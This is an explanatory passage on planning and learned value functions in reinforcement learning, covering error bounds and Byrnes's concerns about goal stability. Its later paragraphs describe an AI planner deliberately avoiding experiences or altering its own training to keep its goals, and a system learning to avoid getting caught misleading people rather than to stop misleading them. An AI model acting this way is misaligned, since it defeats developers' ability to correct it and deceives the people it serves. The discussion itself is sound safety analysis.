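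The search can also help correct the evaluator. If the search counts true rewards, its results are more accurate than the evaluator's scores, and training can move the scores toward those results. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) used planning to cope with value errors and to make value learning faster and more stable. With better values, the planner did not have to look as far ahead. The system learned tasks such as humanoid walking from the equivalent of a few minutes of real experience.

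However, repeated improvement doesn't guarantee a good result if errors persist. Suppose each round of training leaves an error of up to ε in the current policy's values, and the next policy chooses by looking one step ahead with those values. *TD-M(PC)²* bounds the long-run loss by 2γε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 18, ten times the bound for a single evaluator within 0.1 of the optimal values.

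The search may also keep the evaluator from getting the evidence that would correct it. A robot that always goes to yellow signs never arrives at a dock without one, so it never gets the reward that would raise the dock's value. This can happen by accident, but Byrnes points out that a planner could do it deliberately if it understood its own training. Some people avoid trying cigarettes because they don't want to start craving them, and a planner could similarly avoid experiences that would change its goals. It could even alter its own learning process. Byrnes expects advanced AI to resist changes to its goals by default, because a system that stops pursuing a goal is less likely to achieve it, but he doesn't think this is inevitable, since people often welcome changes in what they want.

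Developers might want to stop the updates before the evaluator learns to exploit flaws in the reward. Byrnes doubts that simply stopping early would work, because training may learn the unwanted goal first. For example, a system might learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people's annoyance at being misled is easier to observe.

An evaluator can come to favor different plans even after it stops learning. It scores states as the world model represents them, so changes in the world model can change its scores. Byrnes raises this problem for goals such as "human flourishing", a concept with many associations that usually go together. As a system learns more, it may find plans that fit some of those associations and violate others, and its earlier training doesn't clearly determine which of them should count.
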